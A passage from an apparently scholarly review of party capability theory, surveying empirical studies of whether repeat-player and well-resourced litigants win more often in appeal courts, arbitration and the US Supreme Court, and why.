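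A 5-point lead is tiny if one expects wealth to dominate the courts, given how far apart the parties are in resources, but its appearance in nearly every subsample needs explaining if the courts are neutral. Wheeler and colleagues leaned towards taking it seriously, but reported that their best statistical models left about 80 per cent of the variation in outcomes unexplained. In private disputes, the stronger side's lead also shrank from 6.3 points in 1870–1900 to 1.8 points in 1940–70.

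Wheeler and colleagues considered three explanations for the stronger parties' lead: the law favours them, judges favour them, or they litigate better. To test these, they compared large organisations with small ones. A legal rule or judge that favours business should help a corner shop as much as a railway, but business organisations had a net advantage of 16.3 points over proprietors. City and state governments likewise led small-town governments by 23.2 points, although in only 34 cases. They concluded that ability to litigate was the main cause. Stronger parties kept a lead of 5.4 points even when law firms represented both sides, but firm membership is a crude measure of a lawyer's skill, and other studies isolate the lawyer's contribution better.

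Their inference has two weak points. First, individuals are presumably weaker than small businesses, yet they did better against large opponents, which suggests that judges may have sympathised with individuals. Second, litigating ability includes the foresight that Galanter described. A company that keeps better records has a stronger case when a dispute arises, and an appeal judge who finds for it is deciding correctly.

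The 1999 article on the federal appeal courts, which used a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988, found wider gaps. Individuals won 26.1 per cent of their appeals, businesses 30.8 per cent, state and local governments 45.0 per cent and the federal government 51.3 per cent. The net advantage over individuals was 6.3 points for businesses, 19.5 for state and local governments and 34.5 for the federal government. When Songer and colleagues divided the 64 years into five periods, the presumed weaker party came out ahead in only one pairing, in 1961–69, when individuals led businesses by 6.4 points and the judiciary was at its most liberal.

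Songer and colleagues then estimated how much the type of litigant mattered, allowing for whether the case was criminal and whether Democratic or Republican presidents had appointed most of the judges. They ranked litigants from 1 (an individual) to 4 (the federal government). Across 8,334 decisions, each step up by the appellant multiplied its odds of winning by 1.39, and each step up by the respondent, the party defending the appeal, multiplied the appellant's odds by 0.90. The three steps from an individual to the federal government therefore multiply an appellant's odds by about 2.7, enough to raise a 26 per cent chance of winning to about 49 per cent. The appellant's odds were also 1.61 times as high when the panel's politics ran against the decision under appeal as when they agreed with it.

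Songer and colleagues used the difference between 1.39 and 0.90 to ask whether wealth or experience mattered more. Money should help appellants and respondents about equally, because it buys research and good lawyers for both. Experience should help appellants more, because only the party that lost below can decide whether to appeal, and an experienced litigant should be better at judging which defeats are worth appealing. Since the appellant's type mattered more, they tentatively concluded that experience counted for more than wealth. If they are right, some of the repeat player's success comes from bringing stronger appeals, which doesn't require judges to have found its arguments more persuasive than the merits deserved.

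The gap was larger in these courts than in state supreme courts. Songer and colleagues suggested that this was because the federal appeal courts must hear every appeal within their jurisdiction, so they handle many routine cases under time pressure and may rely more on the parties to frame the issues. Advocacy would then matter more where judges are busiest. But a court that must hear every appeal also hears more hopeless ones, and if individuals bring most of those, the gap would widen even if advocacy had no effect.

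### How much of the government's lead is advocacy?

The federal government won 70 per cent of its cases in these courts, counting both roles. It took part in more than half of the published decisions after 1946, which makes it the clearest repeat player. But it also differs from other litigants in ways unrelated to practice or skill.

One difference is the criminal cases. A convicted defendant cannot settle, may be facing years in prison and often has a lawyer at public expense, so even a weak appeal is worth bringing. The federal government's net advantage over individuals was 34.5 points overall, 43.2 in criminal cases and 26.7 in civil ones. For state and local governments, the advantage was 19.5 points overall and 11.1 in civil cases.

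The remaining advantage still includes the effect of deference. When someone challenges a federal agency's decision, legal doctrine generally requires judges to give weight to the agency's expertise, which helps the government however well it argues. Songer and colleagues offered deference as one explanation but did not measure it. A comparison with the states suggests that its effect could be large. In civil cases before state supreme courts, governments of all sizes led individuals by only 4.8 points, compared with the federal government's 26.7 points in the federal courts. Better federal lawyers or a different mix of cases could account for some of that difference.

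General deference to public authority cannot fully explain governments' success, since small-town governments in the state courts had a net disadvantage of 1.6 points. Larger governments there were the appellant in only 29 per cent of their cases, against more than half for businesses and individuals, and Wheeler and colleagues thought these governments chose their appeals carefully. Less than a quarter of the federal government's lead over individuals is associated with criminal appeals, and the studies cannot show how much of the rest comes from deference, selection or advocacy. Advocacy could account for at most the full 26.7-point lead in civil cases, and probably accounts for much less.

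### Other high courts

McCormick (1993), in *Party Capability Theory and Appellate Success in the Supreme Court of Canada*, examined all of that court's reported decisions from 1949 to 1992. He separated the federal government from the provinces because grouping them could make the provinces look successful when only the federal government was. The federal government had a net advantage of 20.4 points, big business 15.0 and the provinces only 3.7. Other businesses were 5.9 points behind their opponents, and individuals were 9.6 points behind. Big business did better than the provinces, so the ranking by type of party held only in part.

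Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992), in *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*, studied the US Supreme Court from 1953 to 1988 and found a weaker relationship. The table compares the four sets of courts, though the party types do not match exactly across studies.

| Net advantage, in points | US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | US Courts of Appeals, 1925–88 | Supreme Court of Canada, 1949–92 | US Supreme Court, 1953–88 |
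|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | – | +25.6 | +20.4 | +35.9 |
| State or provincial government | +11.8 (with large cities) | +15.6 (with local) | +3.7 | +11.2 |
| Local government | −1.6 (small towns) | – | −2.5 | −6.3 |
| Big business | +6.4 | – | +15.0 | −19.3 |
| Other business | +3.1 (all organisations) | −2.8 (all businesses) | −5.9 | −11.9 |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −12.6 | −9.6 | −17.4 |

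In the US Supreme Court, big business did worse than individuals. Poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments, and members of minorities did better than businesses or local governments in cases against them. The poor did better when the court was liberal, and business did better when it was conservative. (Roosevelt Forward's *The Supreme Court's Pro-Wealthy Bias Is Growing* (2026) similarly describes the justices' votes for the wealthy dividing along party lines over time.) McCormick, however, took the same results to mean that ideology explained the changes from period to period, while resources were still related to success over the whole span. Big business's record does not fit his reading, though the federal government's does.

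Burton Atkins (1991) found that in the English Court of Appeal, governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals. Preliminary work on the high courts of India and South Africa showed the same order, and Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan (2024) have since extended the comparison to about 15,000 outcomes in the high courts of six countries.

In the Philippines, the usual advantage of better-resourced parties was reversed. Stacia Haynie found in 1994 that individuals there had a net advantage of 13.7 points between 1961 and 1986, while governments had a net disadvantage of 10.8. She suggested that courts in developing societies may support redistribution to win public acceptance. That explanation does not easily fit India, where better-resourced parties still seem to win more often.

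### When repetition goes with losing

Appeal decisions are a small part of litigation. *Whither repeat players?* (2023) covers a much larger part, the 9.8 million commercial disputes involving companies and other legal entities in Russia's commercial courts from 2012 to 2019. Parties that were in court more often were generally less successful.

The article attributes this to how parties end up in court. A company that habitually leaves its suppliers unpaid will face repeated claims and lose most of them because it owes the money. It becomes a repeat player "in spite of" itself. The article concludes that researchers should stop treating frequent litigation as a sign of capability.

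This is strong evidence against using the number of lawsuits as a measure of advantage, because it covers every dispute in the system over eight years rather than a sample of appeals. It is weaker evidence against Galanter's own argument, because a company that keeps defaulting is more like the much-sued debtor than the insurer. Most of the parties were also organisations, so there were few contests between an organisation and an individual, the kind that interested Galanter most. **Do Repeat Players Behave Differently in Russia?**, the study of 328 enterprises that Lempert had picked out, also found repeat players unlike Galanter's. The Russian ones were generally less aggressive and less innovative in their use of law, though they often sued one another.

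Zorina Khan's historical study of litigants' wealth, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (2015), also goes against the theory. It is important because it measures wealth directly. Researchers who rank parties by type can always attribute a weak result to having misclassified some of them, which is much harder to do when they measure wealth itself. However, wealth is not the same as experience in court, and a rich person who has never litigated before is still a one-shotter.

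*Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter* (Hamzehzadeh, 2010) follows one company as it gained experience, using a random sample of 226 American labour and employment cases involving the retailer Wal-Mart from the 1960s to the 2000s. Galanter's argument predicts that Wal-Mart would do badly while it was a one-shotter, up to the 1980s, and well once it became a repeat player. Hamzehzadeh found that the cases supported this prediction. Following one company removes the differences between companies, but Wal-Mart also became vastly richer over those decades and employment law changed, which could also explain the result.

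### Which disputes reach a judgment

The Russian result depends on who gets sued. The choice between settling and going to trial, which George Priest and Benjamin Klein modelled in 1984, creates a further problem. Two parties who agree about the likely result of a trial can both save money by settling. In their model, disputes reach trial when the parties disagree by enough to outweigh the cost of a trial, which is most likely when the case is close.

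In a simplified version, each dispute has a strength, and the judge finds for the claimant whenever it is above zero. Each side's lawyer separately estimates the strength, with an error equally likely to fall anywhere from one point too low to one point too high. A lawyer whose estimate is +0.5 knows only that the true strength lies between −0.5 and +1.5, and so puts the claimant's chance of winning at 75 per cent. The claim is worth 100, and a trial costs each side 15.

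Write *P* for the claimant's own estimate of the chance of winning and *D* for the defendant's estimate of that same chance. The claimant expects 100*P* − 15 from a trial and will not settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost 100*D* + 15 and will not pay more. They go to trial only if the claimant wants more than the defendant will pay, which means

*P* − *D* > 0.30.

If the true strength is 5, both lawyers are certain that the claimant will win. The claimant will take anything above 85 and the defendant will pay up to 115, so they settle. If the true strength is 0.1, the claimant's lawyer might estimate it at +0.5 and put the claimant's chance of winning at 75 per cent, while the defendant's lawyer estimates it at −0.3 and puts that chance at 35 per cent. The claimant then wants at least 60 and the defendant will pay at most 50, so the case goes to trial.

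Disputes stronger than +2 or weaker than −2 never reach trial, because both lawyers are certain of the same result. Between those limits, a dispute just above zero is as likely to be tried as one the same distance below. Claimants therefore win half the trials, even if most disputes favour them. For example, they would win 80 per cent of disputes if all were tried, when strength is spread evenly from −2 to +8.

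If the court then changed the rule in defendants' favour, so that a claimant needed a strength above 3, claimants would have winning cases in only half of all disputes. Lawyers would adjust their estimates, the close cases would lie around 3, and claimants would still win 50 per cent of trials. Claimants would lose a great deal from the change, but through lower settlements and abandoned claims. An even split at trial is therefore not evidence that the law is neutral.

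The split is exactly even here because the lawyers predict fairly well. If their errors were much larger, the band would extend below the weakest dispute, and claimants would win more than half the trials because most disputes favour them. As prediction improves, the win rate approaches 50 per cent, whatever the mix of disputes.

The pattern changes when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that a defeat costs the defendant 200, because other claimants would use the ruling, while the claimant still stands to gain 100. The defendant will pay up to 200*D* + 15 to avoid a trial. The lawyers who put the claimant's chance at 75 and 35 per cent now settle, because the claimant wants 60 and the defendant will pay up to 85. No case goes to trial unless the defendant puts the claimant's chance below 35 per cent. Across all the possible errors, claimants win only 20 per cent of the trials, even though the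 defendant's lawyers are no better than the claimant's and the judge is impartial.

This defendant wins most of its trials only because it pays to settle the cases it might lose. Unlike the firm that litigated to shape the rules, it gains no precedent by winning.

### Reading a win rate

Wheeler and colleagues included a version of this argument among their hypotheses. If both sides have competent lawyers and settle the one-sided cases, only close cases should reach a state supreme court, and no type of party should come out ahead. The stronger parties' lead of 5.2 points counts against the version that assumes equal stakes. It is consistent with unequal stakes even if both sides are equally skilled, because a bank that will face the same question again has more to lose than one borrower.

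The model describes appeals less well than trials. Some courts uphold 60 or 72 per cent of decisions, far from an even split, partly because many appellants go ahead with poor odds. Convicted defendants, who cannot settle, are the extreme example. Their win rate is a better guide to the strength of their cases than a win rate in commercial litigation, because their cases have been filtered so little.

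People also differ in how readily they sue. Eisenberg and Farber, in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assumed that litigation costs vary more among individuals than among companies. On that assumption, individual plaintiffs are a less typical group than corporate plaintiffs. Some will press weak claims that a company would drop, and that alone will make individuals lose more often.

A persistent gap in win rates between two types of party is thus good evidence that they differ in some respect, such as stakes, information, skill, the merits of their cases or their treatment by the judge, but it cannot show which. A small gap does not show that the advantage is small, because win rates omit the injured pedestrian who takes $30,000 for a claim worth $50,000 and the tenant who never sues. Lempert went further and argued that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves"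 do so well in social life.

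## Does the advantage come from the lawyer, from familiarity or from choosing the judge?

To isolate one cause of stronger parties' success, a researcher needs to compare cases in which that cause varies while the others stay the same, such as similar clients with different lawyers, or one lawyer before different judges. Several studies come close to this, and they find different causes in different courts.

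### Better lawyers

Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, asked how much of the stronger parties' success comes from their lawyers. They scored each side's legal team in federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 on how many earlier appeals in these courts the advocate had taken part in, whether the advocate had attended one of 15 elite law schools, and how many lawyers worked on the case. They also interviewed more than 60 of the courts' judges.

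Stronger parties did have better teams by this score. The federal government's advocates had a median of 19 earlier appeals, against 5 for large corporations' advocates, though the corporations' advocates had more often attended an elite school (30 per cent against 24). But party type and case features together accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the scores, so the researchers could estimate the effects of lawyers and parties separately.

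The researchers compared appellants whose legal teams were clearly stronger than their opponents' with appellants whose teams were clearly weaker (one standard deviation above and below the average gap). The better-represented appellants were 8 percentage points more likely to win a judge's vote, but only 4 points more likely after controlling for the type of party on each side. About half of the apparent effect of lawyers was therefore associated with the type of client, and could reflect judges' deference to governments or some clients having stronger cases. In disputes without the federal government, the difference was 8 points even with that control, so lawyers seem to matter most when no party has the government's other advantages.

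When the researchers entered the three parts of the score separately, team size and law school still predicted votes, but the advocate's earlier appeals did not. This counts against the idea that advocates win because of their experience. It fits better with the idea that money buys more lawyers and better credentials.

Lawyers explain very little of the government's success. A judge was 37 percentage points more likely to vote for the appellant when it was the federal government than in a case without the government. The difference was still 36 points after the researchers accounted for the lawyers on each side. Many of the judges praised the government's lawyers, but most of them also said that the government wins because it screens its appeals. One said that the government challenges a social security award only when it thinks the award is outrageous. Another thought that screening probably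 mattered more than the quality of argument, because public defenders often argue well too.

The voting data support the judges on this point. The federal government's advantage was more than four times as large when it was the appellant, the side that chooses whether to appeal, as when it was defending an appeal. Szmer and colleagues found that other strong parties had no measurable advantage as appellants and did better only when defending. The 1999 article on the same courts had inferred that experienced litigants choose their appeals better, because the appellant's type had a larger effect than the opposing party's. The later data support that inference only for the federal government.

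Szmer, Johnson and Sarver (2007), in *Does the Lawyer Matter?*, analysed 1,042 decisions of Canada's Supreme Court from 1988 to 2000. Appellants whose legal teams were one standard deviation above average in experience were about 8 percentage points more likely to win than those whose teams were one standard deviation below. For team size, the difference was almost 10 points. The title of Queen's Counsel, an honour provincial governments give lawyers, made no difference. In Canada it reflects length of practice and public reputation more than skill as an advocate.

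The type of party made a difference of 17 points, more than either feature of the team. Canadian governments kept their advantage after the researchers adjusted for their lawyers' experience, as the American government did in the federal appeal courts. But McGuire found in 1998 that the federal government's advantage in the US Supreme Court disappeared after the same adjustment. The difference may come from how governments organise their lawyers. Fewer than 20 lawyers in the Solicitor General's office usually handle all the American government's Supreme Court cases, while Canada sends lawyers from local offices of its Justice Department.

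Some of the Canadian justices Songer interviewed in 2002 doubted that lawyers change results. One estimated that in about three-quarters of cases it did not matter which side had the better lawyer. That justice and another thought a good advocate could still affect how the court wrote its opinion, including how narrow the ruling was. If they are right, studies that count wins miss a part of the lawyer's influence that carries over into later cases. A 2008 study by Corley, which Szmer and colleagues cite, supports them. It found that US Supreme Court opinions borrowed more language from the briefs (written arguments) of expert lawyers.

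The best evidence that lawyers' skill affects decisions through argument comes from the grades Justice Harry Blackmun gave to oral arguments in the US Supreme Court. Johnson and colleagues found in 2006 that more experienced and better-credentialed lawyers got higher grades, and that the grades helped to predict how the justices voted. *Does the Lawyer Matter?* describes this as the first direct evidence of a causal link between a lawyer's ability and judges' decisions. However, a judge may grade an argument generously because he already agrees with it.

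### Lawyers who cannot choose their cases

In all these studies, lawyers and clients choose each other. A well-known advocate can turn down hopeless appeals, and a client with a strong case may find it easier to hire such an advocate. A good lawyer's record therefore partly reflects the cases the lawyer accepted, and no list of case characteristics will capture everything a lawyer notices when deciding whether to take a case.

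Random assignment helps separate a lawyer's effect from differences between cases. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) uses felony cases from the public defender's office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office assigned cases to its lawyers at random, so over many cases each lawyer should have received a similar mix of clients and charges. If one lawyer's clients consistently got shorter sentences, the difference should be due to the lawyer.

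The lawyers did differ. In a companion paper, *Understanding High Skill Worker Productivity Using Random Case Assignment* (2008), Abrams and Yoon found that knowing which lawyer had handled a case doubled the share of variation in sentence length they could explain from the case and the defendant, though that share may still be small. Lawyers who had been in the office longer got better results. Law school and gender made no detectable difference, but Hispanic lawyers obtained sentences up to 26 per cent shorter on average than black or white lawyers.

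The law school result differs from the one in the federal appeals. Appeals may reward different skills from criminal defence. Another possible reason is that graduates of elite schools can choose stronger cases on the open market but not in an office that assigns cases at random. The length-of-service result is some evidence that repetition helps, though lawyers who did badly may have left the office sooner.

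Random assignment does not show how a better lawyer gets a better result. Abrams and Yoon found signs that the differences came partly from plea bargaining, in which the defendant agrees to plead guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. A lawyer who bargains well helps the client without persuading a judge, so the quality of argument in court can explain only part of the effect they measured. They also compared salaried lawyers in one office, and the gap between a defender with a heavy caseload and a corporation's team of specialists could be much wider.

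Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) ran a similar test in a large Texas county that appoints lawyers to misdemeanour defendants almost at random. They estimated how much each lawyer adds to the chance that a case is dismissed, then checked that lawyers with high estimates had not received easier cases, judging by the recorded facts. Studies of this kind measure differences between lawyers, whereas randomised trials of legal aid measure the effect of being offered a lawyer.

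### Meeting the same judges again

An advocate can be good in general, or good before particular judges. Immordino, Oliviero and Vasca (2026), in *Relationship–Specific Capital in Public Decision-Making*, separated the two using decisions made from 2017 to 2022 by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The court reviews questions of law and procedure, not the facts. Lawyers need special admission to appear there, and the same lawyers often return. They cannot pick their judges, because the office of the court's president assigns each case according to its subject and urgency and the judges' expertise and availability.

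A standard panel has five judges, but published judgments name only two, the panel's president and the rapporteur. The rapporteur studies the case, drafts the decision and votes first, and the president usually votes last. For each lawyer in each case, Immordino and colleagues counted how many times the lawyer had appeared before the same president and rapporteur together, including the current case. They limited their main analysis to judges who joined the court after 2017, so that the count would not miss earlier meetings there. This left 50,299 combinations of lawyer and case.

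They measured whether the lawyer won a full victory, meaning that the court accepted every request in the lawyer's appeal or, if the lawyer was defending the earlier judgment, rejected the appeal entirely. Lawyers won full victories 29 per cent of the time. In simplified form, the model is

chance of full victory = *β* × (meetings so far) + case effect + lawyer effect + side and years of admission.

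*β* is the change in the chance of winning each time a lawyer appears again before the same pair of judges. Suppose Rossi and Bianchi are opposing lawyers in a tax appeal, and Rossi is appearing before the pair for the third time and Bianchi for the first. The case effect absorbs whatever the two lawyers share, such as the difficulty of the case, the field of law and the mood of the panel that day, so only differences between them can affect *β*. The model also controls for which side each lawyer is on, because lawyers defending a judgment are about 40 percentage points more likely to win fully.

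Rossi may be the better lawyer. The lawyer effect accounts for this by giving each lawyer a personal average. If Rossi wins half his cases before every panel, however often he has met it, his high win rate does not raise *β*. He raises *β* only if he wins more often when he has met the panel more times.

With both effects in the model, each further meeting was associated with a chance of full victory about 2 percentage points higher, compared with 3 points with the case effect alone. Because 90 per cent of the appearances were first meetings, the standard deviation of past meetings was only about 0.7. Immordino and colleagues reported that an increase of one standard deviation goes with a 5 to 7 per cent higher chance of full victory relative to the average, which would raise a 29 per cent chance to between 30 and 31 per cent. A simpler comparison of first meetings with all later ones gave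 a larger gap of 5 to 6 points.

The association held up in several checks. It was larger in cases where the judgment named lawyers on both sides, and it appeared when the researchers counted meetings with the president and the rapporteur separately. It was weaker when they included all the judges, even those who had joined before 2017. In that check, each meeting was associated with a rise of only about 0.2 points with both effects in the model. The researchers also had to use total meetings over the six years, which included some that had not yet happened when a case was decided.

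The method does not fully control for the merits. The case effect removes what makes a case hard for everyone, but not the advantage of having the better argument. The lawyer effect removes part of that advantage, because it accounts for any constant habit of taking strong cases. The estimate could still be biased if a lawyer's cases get stronger, or the lawyer gets better, as meetings with the same judges add up. This could easily happen in Italy, where the court's divisions specialise, so a lawyer who keeps meeting the same two tax judges is also handling one tax appeal after another. The researchers controlled for the years since the lawyer's admission but not for the number of earlier cases in the same field, so some of the measured effect may come from knowledge of tax law instead of knowledge of the judges.

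### Learning a judge's approach or being favoured by the judge

If familiarity with the judge does help a lawyer win, it could do so in two ways. The lawyer may have learned the judge's approach, for instance that a rapporteur expects the decisive precedent on the first page or has no patience for procedural complaints, and so write a brief that suits that reader better. The judge would then respond in the same way to a newcomer who filed the identical brief. Or the judge may favour the lawyer, so that the same brief does better with a familiar name on it.

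In March 2026, Immordino and colleagues emailed nearly 32,000 lawyers admitted to the court, told them of the result and asked them to rate three explanations for it from 1 to 10. The 2,600 who completed the survey gave an average of 6.0 to the lawyer's learning how the panel assesses cases, 4.7 to the panel's assuming that a lawyer it sees often must be more competent, and 4.6 to mutual trust from professional familiarity.

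These opinions come from about 8 per cent of the people asked, and lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that credits their own skill. They are also badly placed to tell whether judges favour them, since they know what they changed in their briefs but not how the judges read them. The other two explanations also scored well above the minimum.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the effect is good for the justice system. A language model classed about 23 per cent of their answers as mainly positive, 19 per cent as mainly negative and 39 per cent as neutral, but the researchers did not check its labels against human coders. Lawyers who gave more weight to learning tended to be more positive, because they expected fewer pointless appeals and more predictable decisions. Those who gave more weight to the panel's assumption about competence tended to be more negative.

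Credibility is an advantage that falls between learning and favour. A lawyer who expects to return to a court has a reason not to mislead it, so a judge can sensibly rely more on that lawyer's account of the facts and the law. One American judge told Szmer and colleagues that he appreciated federal prosecutors' candour, because they often point out the arguments on both sides. The familiar lawyer has earned this trust, and it saves the court time. But an equally honest newcomer does not get it, so a judge may give the same argument less weight when the newcomer makes it.

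Other research has found that lawyers' ties to judges can be an advantage even when they did not form them by arguing cases. Immordino and colleagues cite evidence that patients in Florida malpractice suits were more likely to recover damages when their lawyer and the judge had attended the same law school. They also cite research on China, where clients won more often when their lawyer was a former judge. Knowledge of how to argue is unlikely to explain the advantage of a shared school, so that advantage points towards favour. A former judge could have both that knowledge and the court's favour.

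An experiment could separate learning from favour by giving judges the same briefs with and without the lawyers' names. If familiar lawyers kept their advantage without the names, the advantage would come from the briefs. The Italian data do not allow this comparison because the lawyer's name and work always appear together.

### When the court chooses the cases

Many high courts decide which appeals to hear, so a party can win or lose at that stage too. Chen, Huang and Lin (2014), in *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, examined this stage separately from the final decision in 2,396 civil appeals to Taiwan's Supreme Court in 2008 and 2009. The court dismissed 61 per cent of them on procedural grounds, usually because the brief had not properly explained the lower court's legal error. It reversed about seven in ten of the appeals it decided on the merits.

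Chen and colleagues ranked the parties from 1 (an individual) to 4 (the central government). Each step up by the appellant raised the chance of getting past the first stage by about 5 points. Hiring three or more lawyers instead of one raised it by 18 points. On the merits, neither the parties' types nor their lawyers made a statistically significant difference.

| Change in the appellant's chance, in points | Of being heard on the merits | Of winning once heard |
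|---|---|---|
| Appellant one rank higher | +5.1 | −0.6 |
| Opponent one rank higher | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Appellant has three or more lawyers | +18.0 | +3.5 |

The contrast between the two stages is clear for the appellant's rank and legal team. It is much less clear for the opponent's rank, whose effect is nearly the same size at both stages. At the merits stage, that effect is not statistically significant by the usual test, mainly because the court decided fewer than a thousand cases on the merits, which makes the estimate less precise.

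The central government did best at the first stage, getting appeals heard, with a net advantage of 28 points over its opponents. Businesses and individuals were both within 2 points of zero. Chen and colleagues concluded that the judges, who spend their whole careers in the state's service, see themselves as part of the government, and that this can influence them because their dismissals cannot be reviewed.

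The court's preference is a plausible explanation for the pattern, but a less troubling one is also possible. The court should take cases that raise legal questions of principal importance, and a government that appeals selectively may bring more of them. The researchers tried to allow for complexity by using the time each case took. But a case takes longer partly because the court has agreed to hear it, so the measure is partly a result of the decision it is supposed to help explain.

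Whatever the reason, an advantage at this stage affects the law as well as the parties. When the court dismisses an appeal, it leaves the legal question unsettled. If well-represented parties get more of their appeals heard, more of the questions the highest court answers will be theirs, even if it answers them impartially. But Flemming and Krutz found no effect of lawyers' experience on which appeals Canada's Supreme Court agreed to hear between 1993 and 1995. In Canada lawyers seem to matter once the court has taken a case, whereas in Taiwan they seem to affect whether it takes the case.

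### Choosing the person who decides

Parties to a lawsuit can sometimes choose a court but rarely a judge. But in arbitration, the parties usually have some say in who decides. Often, the organisation running the arbitration sends both sides a list of names, and each side strikes out the ones it does not want.

An example shows why this helps the repeat player. Suppose the list has five arbitrators, who would find for the consumer in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of otherwise similar cases, and each side may strike two. The company has met all five and strikes the two most favourable to consumers. The consumer has met none of them and strikes two of the other three at random. The remaining arbitrator finds for the consumer 40 per cent of the time on average. If the consumer knew as much as the company and struck the two harshest, the 50 per cent arbitrator would remain. The company's knowledge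 therefore gains it 10 percentage points before either side has argued anything, even though every arbitrator is honest.

A second possibility is that arbitrators change their behaviour. They earn a fee for each case, and a company that arbitrates hundreds of disputes can offer them future work, while a consumer cannot. A slight reluctance to annoy a regular customer would be enough to matter, even if the arbitrator is not corrupt.

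In *After the Revolution* (2015), David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher studied consumer disputes at the American Arbitration Association and found that companies that arbitrated very often did better against consumers than companies that rarely arbitrated. Defenders of consumer arbitration reply that careful screening would produce this result, because experienced companies settle the claims they would lose.

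The reply is plausible, but the Italian method suggests comparing the same company's results before arbitrators it has met and arbitrators it has not, which is a better test than an overall win rate. Screening alone should help the company equally before both. If it did better before the arbitrators it knew, they might have favoured it, it might have learned how to argue before them, or it might have kept the lenient ones and struck the rest.

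Governments have a more powerful version of this choice, one that no private litigant can exercise directly. Kritzer argued in 2003 that the national government dominates litigation because it writes the rules the courts apply and can create and staff the courts. One judge Szmer and colleagues interviewed agreed about the rules, saying that Congress had written burdens of proof and standards of review that often favour the government.

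These causes fall into three groups. Some affect the quality of the argument, some affect the decision-maker, and some change the cases or the bargaining before any judge is involved. Credibility is the hardest to place, because the lawyer earns it by arguing honestly but it affects how the judge reads the argument.

| Cause | What it concerns | Would it remain if the judge did not know who the parties and lawyers were? |
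|---|---|---|
| A more skilful lawyer or a larger team | Quality of argument | Yes |
| Learning how a judge approaches cases | Quality of argument | Yes |
| A reputation for candour | Both | No |
| Favour towards a familiar lawyer | Decision-maker | No |
| A court's preference for certain parties when it chooses cases | Decision-maker | No |
| Choosing the arbitrator or staffing the court | Decision-maker | Mostly, because the choice comes first |
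| Screening which cases to appeal | Neither: the strength of the cases | Yes |
| Skill in plea bargaining or settlement | Neither: the terms of a deal | Yes |

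## Have well-resourced litigants changed how a constitution is read?

A legislature can override a court's ruling on accident claims by passing a new statute, but changing a ruling on what a constitution means usually takes an amendment or a later court decision. The richest evidence on whether litigants have changed how a constitution is read comes from the United States, where the nine justices of the Supreme Court make the final decision on what the Constitution means. The President appoints them for life with the Senate's consent. They choose their cases from petitions filed by parties that lost in lower courts, and they grant fewer than one in a hundred.

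### The return of a specialist bar

In the early nineteenth century a handful of lawyers argued a large share of the Supreme Court's cases, mainly because Washington was hard to reach. Once travel became easier, newcomers argued most cases. For much of the twentieth century only the Solicitor General's office appeared before the Court constantly. Lazarus (2008), in *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court*, dated the return of private specialists to 1985, when the law firm Sidley Austin hired Rex Lee, a former Solicitor General, to build a Supreme Court practice for business clients. Rival firms then hired advocates away from the government. The subtitle of Pilaar's *The Making of the Supreme Court Bar* credits business with creating "a Solicitor General for the Private Sector".

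In 1971 Lewis Powell, then a lawyer in Virginia, advised the US Chamber of Commerce to hire lawyers of national standing and choose which cases to take part in. He described the courts as perhaps the most important instrument of social, economic and political change. Two months later President Nixon nominated him to the Supreme Court. The Chamber opened its litigation centre in 1977.

Lazarus counted lawyers as experts if they had argued at least five cases before the Court, or if their organisation had argued at least ten. His figures leave out the Solicitor General's office.

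| Term beginning in October | Petitions granted | Filed by experts | Experts' share | Arguments by advocates with ten or more earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 102 | 6 | 6% | 7 |
| 2000 | 68 | 17 | 25% | 12 |
| 2005 | 67 | 24 | 36% | 22 |
| 2007 (to January 2008) | 65 | 35 | 54% | 32 |

*The Echo Chamber*, a 2014 Reuters investigation of petitions from 2004 to 2012, identified 66 lawyers who made up less than 1 per cent of those who had filed petitions but took part in 43 per cent of the cases the Court decided. *The Supreme Court's Inner Circle* (Feldman, 2025) matched the advocates in every argued case from the 2020 to 2024 terms to their firms and offices, and again found appearances concentrated among a few.

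These counts show who appears, but not how much difference their skill makes. Specialists advise clients against hopeless petitions, as the Solicitor General does, so a high success rate partly reflects screening. The growth of the specialist bar may also result from changes in the Court. Lazarus himself noted that President Reagan's appointments had given companies reason to expect a friendlier hearing, and clients pay more for advocates when they expect to win.

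Outside support raises the same difficulty. In the 2005 term the Court granted about 2 per cent of paid petitions that had no supporting brief from a third party, and 9 of the 16 that had four or more. Specialists recruit such briefs because busy law clerks take them as a sign that a question matters to people other than the petitioner. But they are also easier to recruit when the question is important.

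### A constitutional limit on punitive damages

Punitive damages are money that a jury awards to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the victim. The Constitution does not mention them, but it forbids the states to take anyone's property without "due process of law". From the mid-1980s, companies argued that very large awards violated this rule, though they had little precedent to cite. According to Lazarus, the justices most likely to dislike large awards were also the most reluctant to read new limits on the states into the Constitution.

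Lazarus listed eight cases between 1986 and 2007 in which companies persuaded the Court to hear the argument that the Constitution limits punitive damages, each time with 4 to 24 supporting briefs. Lawyers who became leaders of the specialist bar argued seven of them. A newcomer argued the other in 1990 and performed badly. The companies lost that case in 1991 and did not use a newcomer again. They also lost in 1993 with an expert. In 1996 the Court struck down an award as excessive for the first time. The award was $2 million in punitive damages from BMW to a car buyer who had lost about $4,000.

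The companies were playing for rules about how the Constitution is read, and party loyalty does not explain the result. The 1996 vote was five to four, and each side included one of the two justices appointed by a Democratic president. In 2003, in a case involving the insurer State Farm, the Court tightened the limit by six votes to three, with Chief Justice Rehnquist, who had dissented in 1996, now in the majority. The Court's membership had not changed between the two cases, so new appointments cannot explain the shift. The companies' argument may have persuaded Rehnquist, or he may have accepted the 1996 ruling as settled law. If he accepted it as settled, the earlier victory had changed the reading even for a judge who disagreed with it.

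The case that advocacy made a difference is stronger here than in the counts of petitions, but the companies were arguing against something the conservative justices probably already disliked. Lazarus was also a participant, having argued against one of the specialists in a railway case and directed an institute that helps lawyers rehearse Supreme Court arguments.

### Who uses the right to free speech

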